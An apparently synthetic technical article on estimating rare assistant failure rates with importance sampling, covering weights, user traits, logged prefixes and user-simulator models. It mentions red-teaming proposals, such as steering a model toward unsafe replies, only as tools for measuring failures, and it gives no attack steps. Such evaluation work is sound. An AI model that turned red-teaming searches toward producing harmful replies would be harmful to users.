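# The deployment probability of conversation histories in importance sampling

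## Rare failure rates and importance sampling

Importance sampling is a statistical method for estimating an average over one probability distribution from samples of another. Physicists, chemists and financial engineers have long used it to study rare events, which ordinary sampling almost never produces. More recently, AI researchers have applied it to language models, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. They use it to estimate how often a model does something that hardly ever shows up in a test.

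Rare failure rates are of interest because deployed models handle so many messages. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a failure that follows one message in 100,000 would occur about 25,000 times a day, but a test of a few thousand conversations would most likely show none.

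### The failure rate and the cost of plain sampling

An assistant replies to more than the latest message. It also has the user's earlier turns, its own earlier replies, the results of any tools it has called and whatever memory the product stores between sessions. The word *history*, written h, covers everything the assistant has in front of it when it replies. Real use produces some histories often and others almost never. Write p(h) for the probability that deployment assigns to a history, and call p the *target density*. Write f(h) for the probability that the assistant's reply to h is a failure, under whatever definition of failure the tester has chosen. The *failure rate* is then an average over real use:

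μ = Σ p(h) f(h), summed over all possible histories.

So μ depends on both the users and the model. It can change when different people start using the assistant, even if the software stays the same.

The simplest way to estimate μ is to draw n histories from real use, let the assistant answer each one, and report the share of failures. The chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − μ)ⁿ, which reaches 95% at roughly n = 3/μ. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, that is about 300,000 histories, and a single failure still gives only a very rough estimate of the rate. The relative standard error (the typical error divided by the rate itself) is about one over the square root of the expected number of failures, so an error of 10% requires about 100 failures. That means 10⁷ model runs at a rate of 10⁻⁵ (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*) and about 10¹¹ at 10⁻⁹ (Yang,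 Mittal and colleagues, 2026, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*).

### Why weighting removes the bias

In importance sampling the tester draws histories from a second distribution, the *proposal* q, and chooses q so that failures are common. The raw share of failures is then far too high. To correct it, the tester multiplies each result by a *weight*, the likelihood ratio p(h)/q(h), and averages:

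estimate = (1/n) Σ [p(hᵢ)/q(hᵢ)] · yᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 if the reply to history hᵢ failed and 0 otherwise.

The proof that this is right on average takes one line. A history h turns up with probability q(h), so the expected value of a weighted result is

Σ q(h) · [p(h)/q(h)] · f(h) = Σ p(h) f(h) = μ.

The proposal q cancels out of the estimator's expected value, so textbook treatments, such as the one in *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026), call the estimator unbiased. This holds only if q gives some probability to every history that can occur in real use and can fail, because the sum leaves out failures that q never samples.

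Suppose one history in 1,000 comes from a long, distressed conversation, and the assistant fails on 1% of those and never on anything else. The true failure rate is 0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵. A tester who draws half of all test histories from distressed conversations gives each of them a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. Out of 10,000 tests, 5,000 are of this kind and about 50 fail, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 10⁻⁵, with a relative error of around 14%. Plain sampling would need about five million histories for the same relative error. But the estimate is proportional to the 0.001 share of distressed conversations, and the tests provide no information about that share.

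How much a proposal saves depends on two things, which Yang and colleagues separate in a formula for the estimator's variance:

variance = (μ²/n) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

Here r is the share of tests that fail under the proposal, and χ² measures how unevenly the proposal raises the probabilities of different kinds of failure. In the made-up case, r is 0.005, and χ² is zero because the proposal makes every distressed conversation more likely by the same factor. A search that finds one kind of failure and repeats it would raise r but leave other failures with too little probability, so the few that turned up would have enormous weights. A common precaution, which Kim and colleagues adopt, is to draw a fixed share of the tests from p itself. If that share is a tenth, no weight can exceed ten.

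### Nats, KL divergence and perplexity

The probability of any long text is tiny, so people work with its logarithm. Logarithms with base e are measured in *nats*, and a difference of 1 nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability. If one model gives a history a log-probability of −200 nats and another gives it −203, the two probabilities differ by a factor of e³, or about 20. Two testers who used these models for p would compute weights that differ by the same factor.

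*KL divergence* measures how far a *fitted target* p̂, the model that a tester puts in place of p, lies from p. It is the average extra loss, in nats, from using p̂ to predict data drawn from p, and it equals the sum of p(h) · ln[p(h)/p̂(h)] over all histories. If half of all conversations open with a coding question, but p̂ puts that share at 90% and the share of other conversations at 10%, the divergence is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats. Because this is an average, it doesn't show that p̂ makes the other conversations five times too rare.

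*Perplexity* is the exponential of a language model's average loss per token, and lower values mean better prediction. A model that gives each token in a text a probability of one in 20 has a loss of ln 20, about 3 nats per token, and a perplexity of 20. Small differences in loss add up over a long history. Lowering the perplexity from 20 to 19 reduces the loss by about 0.05 nats per token, but over 1,000 tokens the reduction totals 51 nats, which multiplies the probability of the whole text by about 10²².

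### Targets that the tester writes down

None of this is a problem if the tester defines p. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) defined eight distributions over short inputs of 21 to 34 tokens. One consists of English words, another of hexadecimal characters, and another of fragments of Python code that begin with "if". In each distribution, every token is drawn independently from a fixed table of frequencies, so anyone can compute the exact probability of an input by multiplying table entries.

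Their definition of "failure" was equally formal: the model's most likely next token is one particular token that it almost never picks. They ran three small language models, with one, two and four layers, on 2³² random inputs each (about 4.3 billion) to establish the true rates. For each model and distribution, they then chose 256 target tokens with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method was limited to 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls, in which plain sampling would find even the most common target less than once on average.

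Wu and Hilton tried two proposals. The first keeps the tokens independent but shifts their frequencies towards tokens that raise the target's score. The second takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination. Both beat methods that fit a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolate into its tail. The first proposal did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones. They also say that any method of red-teaming (searching for inputs that make a model misbehave) can become an importance sampling estimator if someone can compute the ratios.

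A follow-up on the same benchmark, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), reports that for the rarest targets importance sampling often finds no triggering input and returns exactly zero. This doesn't contradict the proof, since an estimator that nearly always returns zero and very rarely returns a huge number can still be right on average. Parulekar and Liu also point out that Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true rates before scoring them, and a real tester would not have those rates. The true rates are also imprecise for the rarest targets. At 10⁻⁹, 4.3 billion samples yield about four hits, which gives a relative error of about 48%.

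Parulekar and Liu propose an estimator that moves through the model's activations and never computes an input's probability. It still depends on p indirectly, because it samples from a distribution that they fitted to activations from inputs drawn from p, and a poor fit biases the result. They acknowledge that independent tokens do not capture natural prompts.

Kim and colleagues use a more natural-looking target distribution. They take school maths problems with blanks for names and numbers, generate about 100,000 versions of each, and treat all versions as equally likely. Failures clustered around particular values. On a problem about juggling balls, about 82% of the errors made by gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, occurred in versions with the fraction two-sevenths. Proposals that concentrate on such values needed up to 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling. The target probabilities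 are known exactly because the researchers chose them. If real pupils met the fraction two-sevenths half as often as the researchers assumed, this model's failure rate on the problem would drop by about two fifths.

### Fixing the prompt

Much of the work of 2026 fixes the prompt, so it doesn't have to model what users write, and estimates how often the model's randomly sampled replies are harmful. In the notation above, this is f(h) for a single h. The target density is then the model's own probability for a reply, which is the product of the probabilities it gave to each successive token. The model computes these probabilities as it generates text, so a tester with access to them can calculate the target density exactly. The weight is the product, over all tokens in the reply, of the original model's probability divided by the proposal's.

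With the target settled, research has focused on proposals. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, sample replies from it, and reweight them to estimate probabilities under the original model. Their estimates match brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, such as 500 samples for a probability of around 10⁻⁴. Yang and colleagues instead train a change to the model's weights and reach events as rare as 10⁻⁹. In their most easily checked setting, where a given word has to appear in the output, the average saving in computation was over 800-fold for events below 10⁻⁷. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) use sampling methods from statistical physics to estimate how often a small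 story-writing model produces text that is very hard to read. Liu and colleagues use no separate proposal. They sample from the original model, and partway through each batch of replies they shift effort towards those that seem to be heading for a failure.

However, we can infer little about μ from a perfect answer for one prompt, and the best evidence for this comes from Angell and colleagues themselves. They had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each without any attempt at trickery, and the probability of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimated probability was 5 × 10⁻¹² for a question about how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, and 1.5 × 10⁻³ for one about ways to "belittle" someone based on their gender. The rate in deployment therefore depends on how often people choose each wording. Angell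 and colleagues write that conversations of several turns would call for a *user simulator*, a language model that writes the user's side, and that a model of ordinary users' prompts would be an extremely valuable extension. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from hundreds of test queries to tens of thousands of deployment queries. They also presuppose a query distribution, since they assume that both sets come from the same one.

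### Histories that real users write

No table of frequencies or convention gives the probabilities of histories from real users. A company that keeps logs is better off than an outsider, because it can pick conversations at random from the log to get samples from past use, which is enough for plain sampling. But importance sampling requires the probability p(h) of a history generated by the proposal, and the company can't get this by counting. A conversation of appreciable length occurs only once in the log or, if the proposal generated it, not at all.

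The tester has to use a fitted target p̂ instead, though perhaps only for some factors of the history's probability. The weighted average then converges on μ̂ = Σ p̂(h) f(h), the failure rate if people wrote as p̂ describes. A difference between p̂ and p that more test runs cannot remove is called *misspecification*. The three main candidates for p̂ are user simulators, density models fitted to logged conversations, and models that multiply the frequency of user traits by the probability of the behaviour given those traits. For any of them, the tester needs to know how far μ̂ is from μ.

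## Which parts of a history's probability the weight needs

A tester rarely needs the probability of a whole history. The weight is a ratio, so any factor that is the same under the proposal as in deployment cancels, and the tester only has to calculate or estimate the rest.

### Factors that cancel

Suppose every user has a *trait* z, a lasting property such as age group, purpose or emotional dependence on the assistant. The joint probability of a trait and a history is a product with one factor for each thing that happens:

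p(z, h) = p(z) · Πₜ [ p(uₜ | z, past) · p(aₜ | past) · p(oₜ | past) ]

Here uₜ is what the user writes at turn t, aₜ is the assistant's reply, oₜ is the result of any tool call, and "past" means everything earlier in the conversation. The last turn has only a user factor, because a history stops just before the reply to be tested. The trait affects what the user writes, but it doesn't appear in the assistant's factors, since the assistant has only the text to go on. (A tool that reads the user's own email is an exception, because its results also depend on who the user is.)

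The weight is p(z, h)/q(z, h), and the proposal q has its own version of each factor in p. Factors that are the same in both cancel. For example, if the assistant under test writes all its own replies during the test, its factors cancel, so there is no need to compute them.

The same cancellation is standard in off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well one decision rule would perform from data collected under another. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, weight a sequence of decisions by the probability ratios for the decisions alone, because the probabilities of the environment's responses cancel. In a conversation test, the user's side changes and the assistant is part of the environment. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event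 Simulation*, did the equivalent for self-driving cars. They changed the starting positions and driving styles of the other vehicles, treated the car under test as a black box, and needed no probabilities for its actions.

A factor that cancels doesn't have to be calculated, but it can still be wrong. If the same user simulator writes the user turns in the test and stands in for real users in the target, its probabilities cancel. The target is still a fitted one, so the estimate converges on μ̂ rather than μ. O'Kelly and colleagues similarly say that their accident rate for driving is meaningful only insofar as the behaviour of other drivers can be estimated.

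Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo (2024), in *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models*, write risk as a similar product. They multiply the probabilities of a user, of a conversation given that user and the model, and of an output by the harm that output does. They call the full sum practically infeasible to estimate, partly because there are too many possible conversations and partly because representative data are hard to get. Importance sampling avoids the first problem because it needs ratios only for the histories that a test draws. Representative data are still hard to get, even for factors that cancel.

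### What each kind of proposal requires

The least demanding approach is to change only the mix of users. The tester draws traits from q(z) instead of p(z) and lets each test user write as people with that trait normally would. All the other factors in the history's probability cancel, so the weight is p(z)/q(z). The tester must be able to produce realistic turns but doesn't need to know their probabilities.

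If the tester also changes what users write, for example by instructing a simulator to bring up a subject more often, the weight gains a factor of p(uₜ | z, past)/q(uₜ | z, past) for every changed turn. The tester then needs the numerator, the probability that a real user would have written that turn at that point, which typically comes from scoring the turn with a language model.

The third option is to pick ready-made *prefixes*, which are conversations cut off just before the reply to be tested. The weight then generally needs the probability of the whole prefix in real use, including the assistant's earlier replies, and the probability that the tester picks it. Prefixes from the deployment's own log are an exception. If the tester keeps each logged conversation with a known probability s(h), higher for worrying ones, then q(h) is proportional to p(h) · s(h). The unknown p(h) cancels,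 so the weight is proportional to 1/s(h).

OpenAI has tested models on logged prefixes at scale, though without the skewed selection. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues sample user turns uniformly from recent ChatGPT traffic, keep the conversation up to that point and have an unreleased model write the next reply. They suggest that future work could find failures too rare for their samples by skewing the sampling and correcting for it.

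The earlier replies in these prefixes come from an older model. An exact weight for the new model's deployment would include, for each earlier reply, the new model's probability of that text divided by the old model's. Williams and colleagues leave these ratios out and accept some bias. For GPT-5.4, they estimated that the largest error across 20 categories of misbehaviour would have been about 2.5-fold if the test environment had otherwise been perfect. Their comparison also includes the effect of any change in what users asked between the two deployments, so it is unclear how much of the error comes from the old replies.

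For prefixes from a red-teaming set, the weight must include the prefix's probability in deployment. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives an October 2025 version of GPT-5 a score of 0.976 for "emotional reliance" on a set of test conversations, and warns that error rates on that set are not representative of average production traffic. Converting the remaining 2.4% into a deployment rate requires knowing how probable those conversations are in real use.

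### An example with dependent users

Suppose that one user in 100 has trait D, emotional dependence on the assistant. (The figure is for illustration. OpenAI's own estimate, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, is that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of it.) Every conversation has four user turns. At each turn a D user seeks reassurance with probability 0.2, and any other user with probability 0.02. If all four turns seek reassurance, the assistant's reply to the fourth is a failure half the time. Otherwise it never fails. The true rate is

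μ = 0.5 · (0.01 · 0.2⁴ + 0.99 · 0.02⁴) = 8.08 × 10⁻⁶,

or 8.08 in a million conversations. D users account for 99% of the failures.

Now let half of the test users be D. A D user's weight is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and anyone else's is 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The expected weighted result is

0.5 · [0.5 · 0.02 · 0.2⁴ + 0.5 · 1.98 · 0.02⁴] = 8.08 × 10⁻⁶,

which is the true rate. But only one test in 2,500 fails, because even D users seldom seek reassurance four times running.

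So the tester also makes every user, D or not, seek reassurance with probability 0.8 at each turn. A failing history from a D user now has a weight of 0.02 · (0.2/0.8)⁴ = 7.8 × 10⁻⁵, and one from any other user has 1.98 · (0.02/0.8)⁴ = 7.7 × 10⁻⁷. All four turns seek reassurance in 0.8⁴, or 41%, of tests, and half of those fail. The expected weighted result is

0.5 · 0.41 · [0.5 · 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.5 · 7.7 × 10⁻⁷] = 8.08 × 10⁻⁶,

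again the true rate, up to rounding of the inputs.

| Test histories | Weight of a failing history (D user / other user) | Share of tests that fail | Tests needed for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in real use | 1 / 1 | 0.0008% | 12.4 million |
| Half the users are D | 0.02 / 1.98 | 0.04% | 485,000 |
| Half are D, and turns seek reassurance with probability 0.8 | 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ / 7.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 20% | 860 |

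The ratios 0.2/0.8 and 0.02/0.8 account only for whether a turn seeks reassurance. They are enough if test users word such turns as real users would, because the probabilities of the wording then cancel. If the simulator also writes in an unusual style, the weight must also include the ratio of the wording's probabilities. The tester needs only 860 tests instead of 485,000, but now relies on the values 0.2 and 0.02, each raised to the fourth power, as well as on the 1 in 100.

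### Weighting by a trait that nobody observes

The weight can depend on a trait z that appears nowhere in the conversation and that no log records, because the tester assigns a trait to each test user and so knows z for every history in the test. For real users, the weight requires only the trait's frequency, which has to come from a source other than the logs. The earlier proof of unbiasedness still holds, with the sum running over traits as well as histories. Since f depends only on the history, summing p(z, h) over all traits gives p(h), which leaves Σ p(h) f(h) = μ.

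A tester could also average the weight over the traits that might have produced a given history. That average is p(h)/q(h), the weight without traits. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill show that this kind of averaging leaves the estimate unbiased and, when each test yields a single result, never raises its variance.

When half the test users have trait D and their turns are left unchanged, any history with four requests for reassurance has an averaged weight of 0.0202, whether or not the user has the trait. Averaging reduces the number of tests needed for a 10% error from 485,000 to about 250,000. This helps because users without the trait contribute half the variance before averaging. They produce only one in 10,000 of the failures in the test, but each of those failures has a weight of 1.98. But averaging requires the probability of the turns under every trait, which the simple ratio p(z)/q(z) does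 not.

### Which users, and a rate per what

These numbers have no meaning until the tester has decided which histories p covers. Williams and colleagues define their target more exactly than most. They report failures per 100,000 turns of ChatGPT traffic, using about 1.3 million conversations with the "Thinking" models of the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. They exclude ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, the coding tool Codex, Temporary Chats, OpenAI's employees, conversations with file attachments, and anyone who has not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models. These rates would therefore not change if an assistant failed much more often on long attached documents.

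The period also matters. For the typical category in that study, rates varied more within one deployment than between successive deployments, although changes to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) may partly explain this.

A failure rate also depends on the unit it is measured in. In *ChatGPT*, heise reports OpenAI's estimates that signs of conditions such as psychosis or mania appear in about 0.07% of weekly users but 0.01% of messages, a sevenfold difference. In the example, 8.08 per million is the rate per conversation. The rate per reply is a quarter of that, since only the fourth reply can fail. If every user held 100 independent conversations a year, about one user in 1,300 would meet at least one failure, and about one in 13 among D users.

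The probability that at least one reply in a conversation fails is at most the sum of the failure probabilities of the individual replies. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on safety over several turns, uses this bound to show how small risks per reply can add up. The sum overstates the failure rate per conversation if failures tend to occur together, as they would with an assistant that keeps behaving badly once it starts.

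The trait frequency has to be measured in the same unit as the rate. If D users were 1% of users but each held three times as many conversations as other people, they would account for 2.9% of conversations, and the rate per conversation would be 23.6 per million instead of 8.08. Sampling turns uniformly from a log, as Williams and colleagues do, favours heavy users further, because a conversation with 20 user turns has 20 chances of being selected.

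The target distribution also includes the probability that a user continues after each reply. The example avoids this issue by giving every conversation four turns. If instead only 60% of users continued after each reply, 0.6³, or 22%, of conversations would reach a fourth turn, and the rate would fall to 1.7 per million. A test that always runs for four turns would have to multiply its weights by that 22%. If D users stay longer than others, this factor depends on the trait.

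Stored memory lengthens a history because its notes come from earlier sessions. OpenAI, for example, has given ChatGPT "safety summaries" for cases in which the risk of self-harm or harm to others only becomes clear over time. A tester who writes such a note by hand needs the probability that real use would have produced it. If the tester instead runs the earlier sessions in full and lets the product write the note, the note's factor cancels. But each user turn the tester steers in those sessions adds a ratio to the weight. If the tester steers every user turn, a four-turn conversation preceded by three four-turn sessions has 16 changed turns.

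### Why weights spread out

Each changed turn multiplies the weight by another ratio, so the weights of different conversations become more unequal. For example, users without trait D might seek reassurance with probability 0.8 in the test and 0.02 in real use. A turn that seeks reassurance then multiplies the weight by 0.025, and one that doesn't multiplies it by 4.9. The average multiplier is 1. But four in five turns in the test seek reassurance, so the typical weight shrinks by a factor of about 14 per turn, while a few conversations with hardly any such turns have enormous weights that keep the average at 1.

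Liu, Bacon and Brunskill prove that this is general. Under mild conditions, a sequence's weight shrinks towards zero exponentially fast as the sequence gets longer, although the mean weight stays at 1, and the variance of the basic estimator grows exponentially. In the lecture slides *Monte Carlo*, Owen (2018) gives a rule from the statisticians Chatterjee and Diaconis that the number of samples a general-purpose estimate needs is roughly the exponential of the KL divergence between p and q. In the example, the divergence is about 6.5 nats with four changed turns, which means around 700 tests, and 15.4 nats with ten, which means around five million.

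A well-aimed proposal can do much better than the rule suggests. If failures required ten requests for reassurance in a row, about 3,600 tests would give a 10% error, because nearly all the failing histories that matter would have the same weight. Spread in the weights does harm when the tester changes turns that have little to do with the failure. If the assistant's failure depended only on the fourth turn, changing the first three as well would multiply the average squared weight of D users' failures by 34, with no benefit.

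Owen's slides contain an example of this, where the goal is to estimate the chance that a software project with ten tasks of random duration takes more than 70 days. Owen first made all ten tasks four times longer on average and drew 10,000 samples. The *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative, was 4.9, and one sample had 43% of the total weight. Owen then lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project, and drew 200,000 samples. This gave an estimated probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, with an effective sample size of 7,470 and a variance about 1,200 times lower than with plain sampling.

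Researchers who test self-driving cars arrived at the same remedy. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, build on a method that changes only critical variables at critical moments and leaves the rest of the traffic natural. They warn that a stand-in model of the car determines what counts as critical. If some situations are dangerous for the real car but not for the stand-in, the test will seldom reach them and may underestimate the crash rate. A tester who changes only requests for reassurance may likewise underestimate failures that have another cause.

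When any reply in a conversation can fail, a tester can weight each failure by only the ratios up to that reply, since later turns can't have affected it. Leaving out the later ratios sometimes reduces variance over long sequences, but it can also increase it. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill construct a two-step case in which leaving out the later ratio doubles the variance, from 0.12 to 0.24, because the errors at different steps no longer offset one another.

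### Densities known only up to a constant

Sometimes a tester can say how probable one history is relative to another, but not how probable either is in absolute terms. Restricting a density to conversations without attachments has this effect, if nobody knows what share of conversations that leaves. The usual answer is the *self-normalised* estimator, which divides the sum of the weighted results by the sum of the weights:

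estimate = Σ wᵢ yᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Any unknown constant in p appears in both sums and cancels. The estimate is slightly biased in a finite sample, but it converges to μ as the sample grows.

The denominator must now be right too, and it depends on ordinary histories. Owen points out that q must give some probability to everything that happens in real use, even histories on which the assistant never fails. The best proposal for a rare event now draws failures half the time, whereas the best proposal for the basic estimator would draw only failures.

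In the example, 91% of conversations in real use come from users without trait D who never seek reassurance. If half the test users have trait D and every turn seeks reassurance with probability 0.8, such conversations make up only 0.08% of the tests, and each has a weight of about 1,140. A run of 1,000 tests has a 45% chance of containing none of them, and the self-normalised estimate is then typically more than ten times too high. The tester would need about 105,000 tests to reduce the error to 10%, compared with 860 for a tester who knows the constant.

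If half the tests came instead from a generator that closely matched ordinary use, and whose probabilities the tester could compute, about 2,100 tests would be enough. Long histories would still be a problem. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that even with self-normalised weights, the number of sequences needed to reduce the error by a constant can double with every additional step.

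## User-simulator language models

A user simulator seems a natural choice for the fitted target p̂, because a language model can assign a probability to text as well as generate it. Multiplying its token probabilities over all the user turns gives the user's part of p̂(h), which doesn't cancel when the assistant under test writes its own replies.

The resulting failure rate is correct if the simulator meets three conditions. It must assign a definite probability to every turn a user could write. That probability must match how often real users write that turn at that point in a conversation. The match must also hold for the rare histories where the assistant fails, which is the hardest condition to check because so few of those histories are on record.

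### Training a model to write the user's turns

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained UserLM-8b, a simulator that several later studies use for comparison. Their data came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They removed near-duplicates from 478,498 English conversations, which left 384,336, and held back about a tenth of the users for validation and testing. They then gave GPT-4o each full conversation and had it write a short summary of what the user wanted, called the *intent*.

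A chatbot learns to predict the assistant's replies, whereas UserLM-8b learned to predict each user turn from the intent and the conversation so far. It started as a version of Meta's Llama 3 with no assistant training. After the last assistant reply, the correct prediction was a special end-of-conversation token. No training example exceeded 2,048 tokens.

The end-of-conversation token matters because a failure rate depends on how long users stay. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) states that a model's probabilities over finite texts add up to one only if the model is certain to stop eventually. If a simulator never ends a conversation, the tester has to supply a stopping rule and its probabilities. Five assistant replies of 400 tokens each nearly fill the length limit, so the model learned little about what users write late in long conversations.

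Cleaning the data changes the target too. Many of the near-duplicates were prompt templates with small variations, and one template appeared in 81,196 conversations. Naous, Laban and colleagues removed these as unnatural, which makes sense for simulating people who type their own messages. But in a deployment where such a template makes up 17% of the traffic, as it did in the raw data, a model trained on the cleaned data would be badly wrong about that 17%. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) built a newer set of simulators using only conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had not flagged as toxic. That filter probably removed many of the histories relevant to a tester interested in harmful replies.

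### From perplexity to density error

Naous, Laban and colleagues measured perplexity on the user turns of 17,943 held-out WildChat conversations and of PRISM, a separate dataset of 8,011 conversations. They compared UserLM-8b and the smaller UserLM-1b with Llama assistants prompted to play a user.

| Test | Prompted assistant, 1b | Prompted assistant, 8b | UserLM-1b | UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
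| WildChat, no intent | 26.08 | 26.19 | 8.30 | 5.60 |
| WildChat, with intent | 16.08 | 21.40 | 7.78 | 4.33 |
| PRISM, no intent | 35.02 | 40.25 | 18.58 | 14.92 |
| PRISM, with intent | 20.80 | 36.29 | 10.33 | 7.42 |

The larger prompted assistant did no better than the smaller one on any test, and with intents it did clearly worse. Training an assistant model to simulate users also worked less well than starting from a model without assistant training. The larger assistant was again the worse starting point, with a perplexity of 27.25 against 18.45 for the smaller one. Naous, Laban and colleagues suspect that assistant training, which relies heavily on synthetic text, moves a model away from the way people write to chatbots.

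GPT-4o clearly keeps its assistant habits when it plays the user. In one test, the simulated user had asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o tried to answer about 61% of the time. It also hardly ever ended a conversation.

The pattern still held in 2026. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues prompted three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 to act as users and got perplexities of 17.48, 13.41 and 15.26, from the smallest model to the largest. After fine-tuning on real user turns, models of the same sizes scored 4.05, 3.33 and 3.30. (These figures aren't comparable with UserLM-8b's, because the test conversations and the division of text into tokens are different.)

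A difference in perplexity between two simulators can change a weight by many orders of magnitude. Without intents, UserLM-1b and UserLM-8b have perplexities of 8.30 and 5.60 on WildChat, so their log-probabilities differ by an average of ln(8.30/5.60) = 0.39 nats per token. Over 100 user tokens, the average difference is 39 nats, or a factor of about 10¹⁷ in the probability of the text. Both models were trained on the same conversations, and a tester could reasonably have picked either.

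A model's loss is the sum of the unpredictability of real users, which no model can remove, and the KL divergence between p and p̂. The unpredictability is the same for both models, so UserLM-1b's extra loss of 0.39 nats per token is all divergence, and its total divergence from real users is at least 39 nats per 100 tokens. No such minimum is known for UserLM-8b, because nobody knows how much of its loss of 1.72 nats per token is divergence.

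A simulator can misstate the probability of a text by a factor of 10¹⁷ without causing a large error in the failure rate. Suppose it makes every common misspelling ten times too rare. It then makes a conversation with 17 misspellings about 10¹⁷ times too improbable, but shifts the missing probability to versions of the same conversation with fewer misspellings. If the assistant treats all the versions alike, μ̂ is still correct.

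The error does more harm when the test histories come from another source, such as a red-teaming set, because the tester then has to score the whole text. The weights will vary for reasons unrelated to failure. If the errors in log-probability are normally distributed with a standard deviation of only 2 nats, the effective sample size falls to about 2% of the number of tests. With errors of tens of nats, a single history would usually have nearly all the weight.

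### What an intent adds

Intents lower UserLM-8b's perplexity on WildChat from 5.60 to 4.33, or by 0.26 nats per token. That doesn't make it a better density for p, because the weight needs the probability of the history and not its probability given a summary. With intents in the model, the probability of a history is

p̂(h) = Σ p(I) · p̂(h | I), summed over all possible intents I.

GPT-4o wrote each intent after reading the whole conversation, so the intent contains information about later turns. If every conversation had exactly one possible summary, the sum over intents would have a single term, p(I) · p̂(h | I). If conditioning on the intent raised the log-probability of 100 user tokens by 26 nats, p(I) would then have to be around e⁻²⁶, or 5 in a trillion, which would roughly cancel the gain.

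The tester can avoid the sum by treating the intent like a trait, drawing intents from the summaries of logged conversations and weighting by p(I)/q(I). But if a red-teamer made up the intent, such as wanting the assistant's approval to stop taking a medicine, the tester can't look up its frequency and has to estimate how many people come to the assistant with that purpose.

Intents seem to matter most at the start of a conversation. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues trained simulators with and without intents and tested them on turns that followed at least one assistant reply. The middle-sized model had a perplexity of 3.13 with intents and 3.21 without. The largest did slightly better without intents (3.06 against 3.11), presumably because the conversation had already shown what the user wanted.

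### Scoring one distribution and sampling another

Perplexity is usually computed from a model's raw probabilities, but testers often sample from a modified version of them. One common modification uses a *temperature* T, where the sampler raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they sum to one. Values below 1 shift probability towards likelier tokens. If three possible tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. A turn that contains ten tokens like the rarest one becomes about four million times less probable.

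*Surprise Masking* (2026) gives the relation for a whole text w:

ln q_T(w) = (1/T) · ln p(w) − Σ ln Z_T, with one Z_T for each token of w.

The rescaling constant Z_T depends on all the tokens the model could have chosen at that step, so a tester who has kept only the probability of the text can't convert it to another temperature.

*Top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold, and discards the rest. With a threshold of 0.9, the three-token example keeps the first two tokens, with rescaled probabilities of two-thirds and one-third. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of these rescaled values, as *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) sets out, so a tester with the full token probabilities can still compute it exactly. But a sequence that contains even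 one discarded token has probability zero. If real users choose a discarded token 2% of the time, the simulator can produce only 13% of their 100-token texts. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) measures this loss of human word choices with an "exclusion rate".

Truncating a user simulator's token distribution gives zero probability to any history in which the user's text contains a discarded token. If the proposal is truncated, the estimate omits any failures on those histories. If the target is truncated, those histories get zero weight, however often they appear in the test. Perplexity computed from the raw probabilities does not reveal either problem, whereas perplexity computed from the truncated distribution would be infinite if even one real user chose a discarded token.

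Output filters can be even blunter. When Naous, Laban and colleagues ran full conversations with UserLM-8b, they stopped it from opening a turn with "I", "You" or "Here", because it did so too often. They also blocked the end-of-conversation token and redrew any turn that repeated an earlier one or had fewer than three or more than 25 words. They computed the published perplexities without these filters. With the filters, a simulated user can't open a turn with "I feel worse today", although many messages from distressed people probably begin that way.

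Redrawing also raises the probability of every turn that passes. If half of all drafts pass, an accepted turn is twice as probable as its score indicates, and four accepted turns in a row are 16 times as probable. The tester can estimate the pass rate by counting redraws, but must do this again at each turn because the rate depends on the conversation so far.

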